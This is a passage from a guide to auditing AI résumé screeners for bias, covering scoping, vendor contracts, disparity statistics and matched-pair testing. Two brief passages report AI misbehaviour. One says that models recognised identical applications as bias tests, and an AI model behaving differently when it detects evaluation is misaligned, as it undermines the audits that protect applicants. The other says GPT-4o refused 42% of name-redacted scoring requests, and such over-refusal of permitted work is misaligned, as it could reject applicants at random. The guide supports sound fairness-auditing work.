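Hospitals often share this responsibility among several people or bodies. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a US survey of hospitals that use models to predict outcomes such as readmission. In 74% of them, more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating the models, and in a quarter there were four. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but each may also expect another to act. The survey had no question about who could switch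 a model off.

The hospital in the example assigns the testing to an analyst and an experienced ward manager, neither of whom chose the product. It gives the director of nursing the power to stop the launch or suspend the screener later. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that an employer needs a manual process ready in case it suspends a screener, and should reconsider past candidates if it discovers bias.

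The completed scope fits on a page:

| Item | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of 3,000 applicants a year a recruiter considers |
| Outputs | 70 or more: recruiter reads it. 50 to 69: reserve list, counted as rejection unless recruiters use it. Below 50: automatic rejection |
| Configuration | Model and parser versions, prompt, job description, score out of 100, one application at a time, cut-offs of 50 and 70 |
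| People | All applicants, especially those trained abroad, carers, older and disabled people; people who abandon the form; patients |
| Harms | Qualified people get no interview; summaries demean or misdescribe them |
| Limits | Name changes move no more than 2% of applications across a cut-off; qualified applicants trained abroad pass at 90% or more of the local rate; no demeaning summaries in the test |
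| Testers | Analyst and ward manager |
| Authority | Director of nursing can stop or suspend use; recruiters then read applications themselves |
| New test | After any change to the configuration |

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires a similar document from public bodies, private providers of public services and some other deployers of high-risk systems. The document must cover the process in which the system will be used, how long and how often it will be used, the people affected, the specific risks, human oversight, and the response if harm occurs. These headings make a good checklist for any deployer, but they do not include a numerical threshold that would block a launch. The duty does not yet apply to hiring tools. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed it in July 2026.

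### How the supply chain obstructs the audit

The hospital can write this scope alone but may need other companies to explain the results. Sharma and Molamohammadi searched three research databases and analysed AI laws from the EU, New York City and Colorado to find out why responsibility for bias in hiring is hard to assign.

Suppliers may use different definitions of fairness, so each part of a system may meet its own standard while the whole system meets none of them. In hiring, for example, a parser may ignore group membership, a ranking algorithm may be designed to produce equal selection rates, and the employer may set a cut-off that satisfies the four-fifths rule.

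Sharma and Molamohammadi use a fictional employer to illustrate other problems. Eighteen months into the contract, the employer's vendor buys the company that made the matching model. The version in use differs from the one described in the original fairness documents. A recruiter later notices that the system is rejecting some groups disproportionately, but nobody can tell whether this began before the takeover. The vendor blames the employer's cut-offs, while the employer blames the model's weightings. The platform that holds a rejected candidate's application has no obligation to share it. Even if someone found the cause, the employer could not change the model and the vendor could not change the employer's settings.

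Sharma and Molamohammadi are too pessimistic about detecting bias when they conclude that no single party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. The employer in their example could have sent matched résumés through the complete system and compared the results without knowing anything about the model. The conclusion is more convincing when applied to explaining bias.

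The hospital can do the same without the vendor's help, provided that it can submit test applications:

- It can change only the name, the country of training or a career gap and see whether the outcome changes.
- It can submit the same résumé several times, or in a different order if the system compares candidates.
- It can have a ward manager read a sample of rejected applications without seeing their scores.
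- It can compare its own records of who applied and who advanced.

These tests can sometimes also identify the faulty component. If résumés from abroad score badly as uploaded files but normally when an analyst types the same details into the vendor's form, the parser is the likely cause. If they score badly both ways, the hospital may not be able to identify the cause, but it can still send those applications to a recruiter or stop using the screener.

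### What to ask for in the contract

The hospital has the most influence before it signs. It should ask for permission to run test applications through its own configuration, because a vendor's terms might otherwise prohibit this. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend several other terms:

- The vendor discloses which definition of fairness each component uses, how it tested for bias and what limitations it knows about.
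- It keeps a history of versions and updates.
- It states whether it shares applicants' data, how long it keeps the data, and whether it uses them to train models for other customers.
- The contract states who must fix each kind of fault, by when and at whose expense, and who is liable when components cause discrimination in combination.

The takeover example suggests adding that these duties continue if the vendor or one of its suppliers changes owner. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* also advises hospitals to ask the vendor for its own risk assessment and an explanation of how it measured accuracy.

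Nobody has shown that such terms reduce discrimination, and Sharma and Molamohammadi describe their proposals as starting points. A small hospital may also have too little bargaining power to negotiate such terms. But vendors respond to demand. One developer told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines. If the vendor will not even let the hospital test the product, the hospital should probably buy another one.

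### Dividing the work

Some tests require access that only the developer can give. Kun describes a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a vendor that trained a separate screening model for each client and checked each one against the four-fifths rule before delivery. Outside researchers examined whether the company had implemented this check correctly, whether demographic data had entered the training, and whether an attacker or a careless employee could cause the system to produce an unfair model. Pymetrics passed, with limitations that the auditors stated. Pymetrics staff helped the auditors with the code, and the company had 30 days to address any negative findings before publication. No customer could have done this audit alone, but it did not cover what each customer's recruiters did with the results.

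Only the deployer can test its own cut-offs, applicants and staff behaviour, but it may lack some of the data. Employers cannot force applicants to disclose their ethnicity or disability, and several deployers of public benefits systems told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that they had difficulty using sensitive data to look for bias. Matched test applications avoid this problem because the tester chooses the characteristics, but they reveal only the effects of differences the tester thought to include.

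Small deployers have the most difficulty doing their share. Chang and colleagues report from survey data that 80% of US hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient records system. Among members of multi-hospital systems, the share that reported testing all or most of their models for bias on data from their own hospital or health system rose from 46% in 2023 to 62% in 2024. Among independent hospitals, it rose only from 30% to 31%. In 2024, 21% of all hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested their models for bias.

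Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed responded. A hospital in a large system could also count a test on patients from another hospital in that system, so the figures may overstate local testing. But the gap is large, and the hospitals left out may be those that need the tests most. Paige Nong, who led a study of hospital AI, says in a University of Minnesota research brief that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients.

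Sharing the work would lower the cost. Kun proposes testing consortia like the one at the University of New Hampshire, where makers of networking equipment pay a neutral laboratory to check that their products work together. Hospitals that use the same screener could pay jointly for one large set of test résumés and one examination of the vendor's documents. Each hospital would still need to run the résumés through its own configuration of the screener and read some of its rejections, but an analyst could probably do that in a few days.

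A hospital that cannot spare those few days might turn off automatic rejection and use the scores only to decide which applications to read first. That protects applicants only if the recruiter reads the whole list. If the recruiter has time to read only the top 300 of 3,000 applications, the screener still rejects the other 2,700.

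## Measuring unequal outcomes

After a system has made decisions, in a trial or in real use, an auditor can examine the deployer's records. The auditor needs one row per person, showing their group, the decision and, if known, whether the decision was right. Somebody who applied five times should count once, because the usual statistical tests assume that cases are independent. Two auditors can still reach opposite findings from the same data if they choose different measures of fairness or make different allowances for chance.

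### Choosing the measure

The selection rate is the natural measure of who gets through, and it requires no information about who deserved to. Bouchard recommends comparing selection rates for screening job applicants but not for predicting disease. The distinction matters when, for example, a hospital uses a model to choose patients for extra care and the need is more common in one group than in another.

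| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need extra care | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Patients the model selects | 150 | 150 |
| Selected patients who need it | 140 | 90 |
| Patients in need whom the model misses | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The selection rates are equal, at 15%, but a patient in group A who needs care is three times as likely to go without it. Each missed patient is a false negative. When a decision gives help, Bouchard compares false negatives between groups, following an earlier audit toolkit called Aequitas. When a decision punishes, as in a fraud investigation, auditors should compare false positives, the people the system wrongly singles out.

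Rejecting a qualified applicant is also a false negative, and an employer would ideally count those too. But it never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so it can only compare selection rates or have a manager review a sample of the rejections. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that a developer has more information because its training data include outcomes. In hiring, though, those outcomes usually cover only people whom some employer hired.

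Reasonable measures of bias can also conflict. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Its developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the dispute as evidence that auditors can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified the criterion for fairness.

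Both claims can be true at once. The figures below are invented, with 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 500 | 250 |
| New arrest after a high-risk label | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low-risk label | 500 | 750 |
| New arrest after a low-risk label | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| False positive rate: high-risk labels among people with no new arrest | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
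| False negative rate: low-risk labels among people with a new arrest | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Each label means the same thing in both groups. Yet among people who stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have a high-risk label. The conflict arises because 40% of group A has a new arrest and only 30% of group B. If *r* is a group's rate of new arrests, *v* is the share of its high-risk labels that prove right, and *m* is its false negative rate, then:

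false positive rate = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − *m*)

If high-risk labels are correct equally often in both groups, but the predicted outcome is more common in one group, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the high-risk labels are never wrong. Better engineering can reduce the errors but cannot remove this conflict. Somebody has to decide which error matters more, and for a tool that can keep people in jail, there is a strong case for giving more weight to false positives.

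New arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. If police watch one group more closely, its *r* will be higher even if its members behave no differently, and that error will affect every measure in the table.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Suppose a résumé screener passes 150 of 300 applicants in group A and 22 of 60 in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 36.7%, and the impact ratio is 0.73, which is below four-fifths. The two-proportion z-test compares this gap with the gaps that chance would produce if every applicant had the same probability of passing. The auditor first calculates the rate for both groups together, then the standard error (the typical size of a chance gap between groups of this size), and then divides the observed gap by it:

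combined rate = 172 ÷ 360 = 0.478

standard error = √[0.478 × 0.522 × (1/300 + 1/60)] = 0.0706

z = (0.500 − 0.367) ÷ 0.0706 ≈ 1.89

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone produces values that extreme only 5% of the time. This gap falls just short. If every number were doubled, so that the screener passed 300 of 600 and 44 of 120, the rates and the ratio would stay the same, but z would rise to about 2.67. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

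The smaller employer should not conclude from its result that there is no gap, because its data are compatible with a true gap of roughly zero to 27 percentage points. A finding of "no significant difference" would mostly reflect how few people had applied.

When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC text of the federal guidelines allows evidence from a longer period, or from other places that use the procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. The employer could add next year's applicants, or ask another employer with the same screener and cut-off to share its counts. This works only if the configuration has stayed the same. For example, if the vendor replaced the model in March, the year's total would combine results from two different systems.

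Raghavan and Kim report that US courts have used other tests of the same kind. With two groups, the basic chi-squared test is the z-test in another form, since its statistic is z squared. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it, so it is safer when some counts are very small.

### How many cases a test needs

An auditor can calculate in advance whether the records will be sufficient. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a gap that really exists, and 80% is a common target. To detect a difference between selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with that power, each group needs about this many people:

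*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 is the significance threshold and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 45% requires about 1,560 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40%, which is exactly the four-fifths threshold, requires about 385 in each.

These numbers are a problem for the hospital in the previous section, which wanted qualified applicants trained abroad to pass at 90% or more of the local rate. If half of the local applicants pass, a breach of that limit could be a difference of only five percentage points. Even with its much larger number of local applicants, the hospital would need about 820 applicants from abroad to detect a difference that small, which would take more than five years if it receives 150 a year. To check its limit sooner, it has to create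 matched test applications, which it can produce in any number.

When a deployer has very many applicants, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% give a z of about 2.2, but few people would call that difference discrimination. Raghavan and Kim note that courts consider the size of a gap as well as its significance. An audit report should therefore give the counts, the rates and the plausible range for the gap, so that readers can judge both.

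### Testing many groups at once

An audit rarely compares only two groups. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system that treats everybody alike, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who reports only the most striking result will therefore often report a difference that arose by chance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, proposed in 1995, limits the share of false alarms among the results the auditor flags. It uses each result's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the 22 of 60 above, the p-value is about 0.059. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. Here is an example with ten groups.

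| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | Above 0.05 | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

The third row is the lowest in which the p-value is within its threshold, so the auditor flags that row and every row above it. This includes the second row, even though its p-value narrowly misses its own threshold. The auditor would have flagged five groups without the correction. Under fairly mild conditions, the correction keeps the average share of false alarms among flagged results to no more than 5%.

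The correction also makes real discrimination easier to miss, and each extra comparison with an unremarkable result makes the thresholds stricter for the other groups. The auditor should therefore name the groups of most concern before seeing the data and keep that list short. Somebody should still read a few applications from the groups in the fourth and fifth rows, because a p-value of 0.03 is a good reason to look further, even though it is weak grounds for an accusation.

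### Groups too small for a test

The number of groups grows quickly when an auditor combines characteristics, but testing each characteristic separately can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a screener passes 60% of Black men and White women but 40% of Black women and White men. If the four groups are the same size, the pass rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants, so separate tests of race and sex would find no disparity.

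Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations, so the hospital's 3,000 applicants would average fewer than 38 per group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for this situation. It compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone else. The choice of test depends on how many people were selected and how many were rejected, counted separately inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a large-sample test similar to the z-test.

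If any count is lower, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. The auditor starts by assuming that every selection rate is equally plausible, then updates this assumption with the actual counts. A computer draws thousands of pairs of rates that are plausible given the records, calculates the gap for each pair, and sets aside the most extreme 5%. If the remaining range excludes zero, the auditor reports a disparity. Group B in the earlier example needs this test because it has only 22 selected applicants. Its range runs from about 26 points below group A to just above equality. Because this includes zero, the auditor doesn't report a disparity, which matches the z-test's result.

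This approach is better than a common alternative that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. On that measure, a 40-point gap for 2% of applicants shrinks to 0.8 points and is easy to miss. However, the approach tests one group at a time, so an auditor who applies it to 80 groups still has to correct for the number of tests.

No statistical method can make up for having very few people in a group. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many rejections a group of ten needs before the test can show a disadvantage. If the system rejects 30% of people overall, the group needs six rejections, and if it rejects half, the group needs nine. If the system rejects 90%, even ten rejections are not enough, and a group in which everyone is rejected must have at least 35 members for the test to show a disadvantage.

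Many screeners pass few applicants. One that passes a tenth could reject all 20 deaf people who apply, and a significance test would not detect the disparity, because 20 people who each had a 10% chance of passing would all fail about 12% of the time. The auditor should then report the plain count, 0 of 20, instead of a ratio that looks more precise than it is. Someone can also read all 20 applications. Merging deaf applicants into a larger category such as "disabled" would make the group large enough to test, but good results for the others could hide the deaf applicants' rejections.

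An audit that leaves out small groups can miss discrimination against them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that New York City's rules for hiring audits allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is the wrong criterion because the number of people it represents depends on the size of the dataset. Among 3,000 applicants, 2% is 60 people, but among 100,000 it is 2,000, which is plenty for a test.

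### When the deployer does not know people's groups

All these calculations require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Employers commonly ask applicants through a voluntary form, and should keep the answers from both recruiters and the screener. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the US government renewed its approval for record-keeping under the federal guidelines until June 2029, and advises federal contractors to continue asking applicants to identify themselves. A separate requirement for companies to report the race and sex of their existing workers is ending. The EEOC voted 2–1 to abolish it in December 2026, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (Hsu, 2026).

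Under the guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep data if a group is underrepresented in the relevant jobs.

#### Guessing from names and addresses

Some applicants will leave the form blank, so an auditor may try to infer their race or ethnicity. One common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are White and 30% are Black, and a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 ÷ (0.7 + 1.2), or about 63%.

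Treating inferred group membership as fact distorts the audit. If the true selection rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.60, and a fifth of the people in each inferred group belong to the other, the measured rates will be 46% and 34%, a ratio of 0.74. Random errors like these make the system look fairer than it is.

But the errors may not be random. The method tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly White areas and have surnames common among White people. If the screener favours the schools in those areas, the auditor will count some of the most successful Black applicants as White, and the gap will look larger than it is. An auditor can check for both problems by running the method on applicants who filled in the form. However, neither a surname nor an address reveals a disability, and applicants who chose not to disclose their ethnicity may object to an employer guessing it.

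#### Worst-case bounds

Gerchick and colleagues use a method that requires no guesses about individuals. They calculate how high or low a group's selection rate could be if everybody of unknown group belonged to it. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the system selected *s*, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, then:

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

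Suppose that 20 more people applied to the employer in the earlier example and did not state their group. Group B's pass rate could be as low as 27.5% (22/80), if all 20 belong to B and the screener rejected them, or as high as 52.5% (42/80), if all 20 belong to B and passed. Group A's rate is 50%, so the ratio of B's rate to A's lies between 0.55 and 1.05. The employer cannot tell from this data whether B is far below the four-fifths threshold or is the more successful group.

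Only about 5% of applicants in this example are of unknown group, but the range is wide because those 20 people equal a third of the number known to be in group B. The smaller the group, the more a few blank forms can widen the range, and blank forms are the norm in the published New York audits.

The employer can narrow the range considerably, because it knows what happened to the 20 even if it does not know their group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting selection rates for people who did not disclose. Say the screener passed 8 of them and rejected 12. The worst case for group B is that the 12 rejected applicants belong to B and the 8 successful ones to A:

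(22 ÷ 72) ÷ (158 ÷ 308) = 0.60

In the best case it is the other way round:

(30 ÷ 68) ÷ (150 ÷ 312) = 0.92

The range is now 0.60 to 0.92, which still includes the threshold but rules out group B having done better than group A.

A milder assumption is that people whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as everyone else. About three of the 20 would then belong to B, and its ratio would lie between 0.69 and 0.80, even if the auditor ignored the decisions made about those 20 people. Gerchick and colleagues also tried this assumption, but the research they reviewed suggested that it is unlikely to hold. People who expect discrimination may be especially reluctant to fill in the form. An auditor can report the milder range beside the wider one but should not report it instead. Neither range allows for chance, so a bound of 0.92 from a small sample is uncertain.

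### What the four-fifths rule leaves out

Raghavan and Kim argue that the four-fifths rule was never a legal standard, though it is easy to apply and many developers treat it as one. In 1988 the Supreme Court described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. After the Justice Department issued an opinion against the guidelines that contain the rule, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, removed references to them from its regulations. OPM still requires job-related selection methods. The change took effect on 31 July 2026 and has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

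The statistical objections are much older than this dispute. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulated selection decisions and found that the rule often indicated adverse impact when the groups did not differ. Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67 at both, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. Even if all 20 applicants to that firm had the same 25% chance of being hired, one sex's hiring rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 78% of the time. The larger firm's gap is better evidence, though its z of 1.63 is not statistically significant either.

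The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is, as the résumé test with a top-10% rule showed. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first firm fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, although its hiring rates differ by only half a percentage point. The second passes with 0.81, although it rejects 27% of Black applicants and only 10% of White ones. Some researchers try to avoid this by comparing the difference between the rates, which is a different rule. Ferrara and colleagues interpret four-fifths as a maximum difference of 20 percentage points, which the rates of 50% and 36.7% in the earlier example would meet.

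When a tool produces scores, the ratio between groups' pass rates depends on the cut-off. An employer could choose the one cut-off at which two groups pass at similar rates, even if the highest scores go mostly to one of them. If recruiters then read applications from the top, the other group is disadvantaged at that stage instead. Developers can also adjust the model itself. Raghavan and Kim describe firms that test a model, remove the data that contribute to a gap, and rebuild it until it passes. This can remove a real source of bias, but the firm may learn little about why the gap arose.

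The most serious limitation of comparing selection rates, however good the statistics, is that the rates can be equal even when a screener judges one group's ability less accurately. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group can do the job. A screener passes the 50 qualified men but picks 50 women at random. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the selection rates are equal, yet about half of the qualified women are rejected while women who cannot do the work are selected.

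A tool's validity, meaning whether it measures what the job requires, is a separate question. Under the federal guidelines, an employer can show validity with evidence that scores predict performance at work, that the test's content represents important parts of the job, or that the test measures a characteristic important for doing the job well. For a healthcare assistant job, the hospital could compare screening scores with ward managers' later ratings of the people it hired. If two methods are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact under the guidelines, so it should compare alternatives before choosing a tool.

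The guidelines also warn that evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants by score. The hospital might be able to show that people who score above 70 make competent assistants. That would not show that an applicant with 90 will be better than one with 75, but its recruiters assume this if they read applications in order of score and stop when the vacancies are full.

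## Edge cases in decisions about people

The hospital can use matched test applications to look for unfair treatment before launch, as long as it chooses cases where the screener might fail and decides beforehand what should happen to each one.

### How counterfactual pairs work

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* recounts that distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same company.

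A recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so these correspondence experiments had to average over many vacancies. A language model that reads each application in a new session has no memory of the last one. The tester can therefore get both decisions on the same résumé. For the hospital's screener, the steps are:

1. Choose an application whose merits a ward manager has already judged.
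2. Copy it and change one cue, such as the name.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the length, layout, file type and place in the queue.
4. Write down the expected result. For a name, both versions should land on the same side of the cut-off.
5. Submit each version several times.
6. Count the pairs with different outcomes, separately for each direction.

A name can suggest age or social class as well as gender, so the tester needs several names for each group. The Japanese study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* combined the country's most common surname with twelve pairs of given names whose final sound and final character strongly signal gender.

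Only the pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs and gave different answers in 1,396 of them. It favoured the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

If names made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would split about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard one for matched pairs, measures how uneven the split is:

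(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. An employer could use far fewer pairs and still have an 80% chance of detecting a bias this strong. That would take about 56 disagreements, or roughly 970 pairs if 5.8% of them disagree, as they did here. Detecting a gap of the same size among unmatched applicants would take about 8,700 people in each group if half of them passed. Pairs built from the same résumé are not independent of each other, so it is better to write more résumés than to keep changing the name on one.

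### Random variation and misleading formats

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. In the Japanese study, the male and female versions of each résumé were identical after the researchers removed the names, but 17% of the pairs received different scores, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness setting to zero.

The tester should therefore also submit pairs of identical copies. Suppose that 4% of these pairs fall on different sides of the cut-off. If changing the name raises this to 5%, and the differences favour men and women equally often, the name probably has little effect. If nine in ten of the differences favour men, the system is biased even though the rate has hardly risen.

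The form of the question can also create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied only a paragraph that hinted at the candidate's cultural background. When the prompt forbade ties, the nine models mostly chose whichever candidate appeared first, which made it look as if they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

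A tie between obvious copies is weak evidence of fairness, though, because the model may recognise the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, sets of four applications with the same content. The models tied every set, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby, and usually recognised the sets as bias tests. To make the test less obvious, the researchers also placed the names on applications of varying quality and balanced the combinations across many sets. They still found no significant effect of names in hiring, lending or medical triage.

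A finding like that is useful only if the test could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They recovered an added gap of half a position almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of a tenth of a position from zero. The hospital can do the same by deducting a few points from one group's scores in a copy of its results and checking whether its analyst notices.

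### When the two versions should differ

Identical treatment is sometimes wrong. When a 30-year-old has abdominal pain, a hospital triage system should account for possible pregnancy in a woman but not in a man. A tester who required the same output for both would make care worse.

Treating groups differently is harder to defend when group membership is used in place of something a doctor could measure. Until 2021, the formulas that most US laboratories used to estimate kidney function raised the result for Black patients, which could delay their referral to a specialist. Before testing a medical system, clinicians should therefore write down which differences between groups they expect and what evidence supports each one.

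Disability can require different treatment in hiring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) notes that US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not merely identical treatment. An applicant who asks for a sign-language interpreter should get the same score as they would without the request, and should also get the interpreter. A test that checks only the score would miss a screener that deletes the request.

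### Names, wording and salary estimates

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) show in *Before a Human Reads the Name* how much a result depends on what the tester changes. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, with a man's and a woman's version for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American candidates. All twelve had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. One human resources administrator appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

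Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In each role, they estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

The men's versions had higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap was not reliably smaller for the senior role.

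To find out how much of the difference in salary estimates came from the names, the researchers also paired men's names with the women's wording and women's names with the men's wording for 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate. "Name" includes the title and pronouns.

| Model | Recruiter: man's name | Recruiter: men's wording | Senior expert: man's name | Senior expert: men's wording |
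|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The wording mattered in all eight cases. The name also mattered in four, where it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. Removing names would therefore have left much of the gap in place.

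The effect of the name is clearer evidence of discrimination than the effect of the wording, because a "technical lead" and a "people manager" may do different work, and rating them differently could be justified. Keita and colleagues also used a language model to write the descriptions and did not check how people would read them. But if women describe the same work in more modest or communal terms than men do, a screener that rewards the men's wording will still disadvantage women.

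The effects of race varied much more between models. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but only five were for Mistral and none for Llama. These results are hard to interpret because each group had its own line about affiliations, and a model might have responded to the activities rather than to race. The models also missed some cues. When the researchers asked four models to identify the candidate's background, the models did so correctly 48% of the time for the Native American versions and 8% of the time for the White versions. Testers should first check whether a model can identify the cues, because a cue it doesn't detect can't affect its decisions.

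The other outputs showed smaller differences. The first job on the men's list was more often managerial, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Recommendations for women used warmer adjectives, but the models had mostly repeated words from the résumé. The men's and women's lists had few job titles in common, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists from the same prompt had about as little in common, so the low overlap may not reflect bias.

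### Removing names

In the Japanese study, the models showed the opposite bias, favouring women. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10 under men's and women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to ignore the name and gender reduced the gap only to 0.14 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Llama's gap in favour of women was statistically significant only with the instruction.

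Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, which the design guaranteed because the two versions were otherwise identical. The result shows that the models reacted to the names, but not that removing names would work on real résumés.

GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, apparently because of its safety filter. If an employer's software records a refusal as a score of zero, replacing names to prevent discrimination could cause it to reject people at random.

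Real résumés contain many other cues. Chen and Xiao left out names and gave every candidate the same language skills, yet the models identified the intended cultural background about 76% of the time from activities and interests. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines a further problem in German résumés, where the grammar often reveals gender.

Researchers disagree about whether the cues that remain after names are removed change decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that models favoured markers associated with Chinese and White men in anonymised résumés from Singapore. Chen and Xiao found that any general effect on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. An employer that removes names should therefore repeat the paired tests afterwards, varying clubs, languages and volunteer work.

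### Where to look for failures

#### People near the cut-off

If the cutoff is 70, a two-point bias can decide the outcome for an applicant who scores 71 but not for one who scores 95. Tests that use only excellent résumés will therefore miss it. In Chen and Xiao's study, every candidate met the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted them all, so those models could not show a gap in shortlisting rates. For the recruitment part of their benchmark, Mekky and colleagues instead chose 500 candidates whose experience was within a year of the job's requirement.

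The hospital could change the names on applications that score between 65 and 75. More than 2% of these may cross the cut-off because they start close to it. The hospital should apply its 2% limit to an ordinary mix of applications and use the borderline ones to see whether the changes favour one group.

#### Small and intersecting groups

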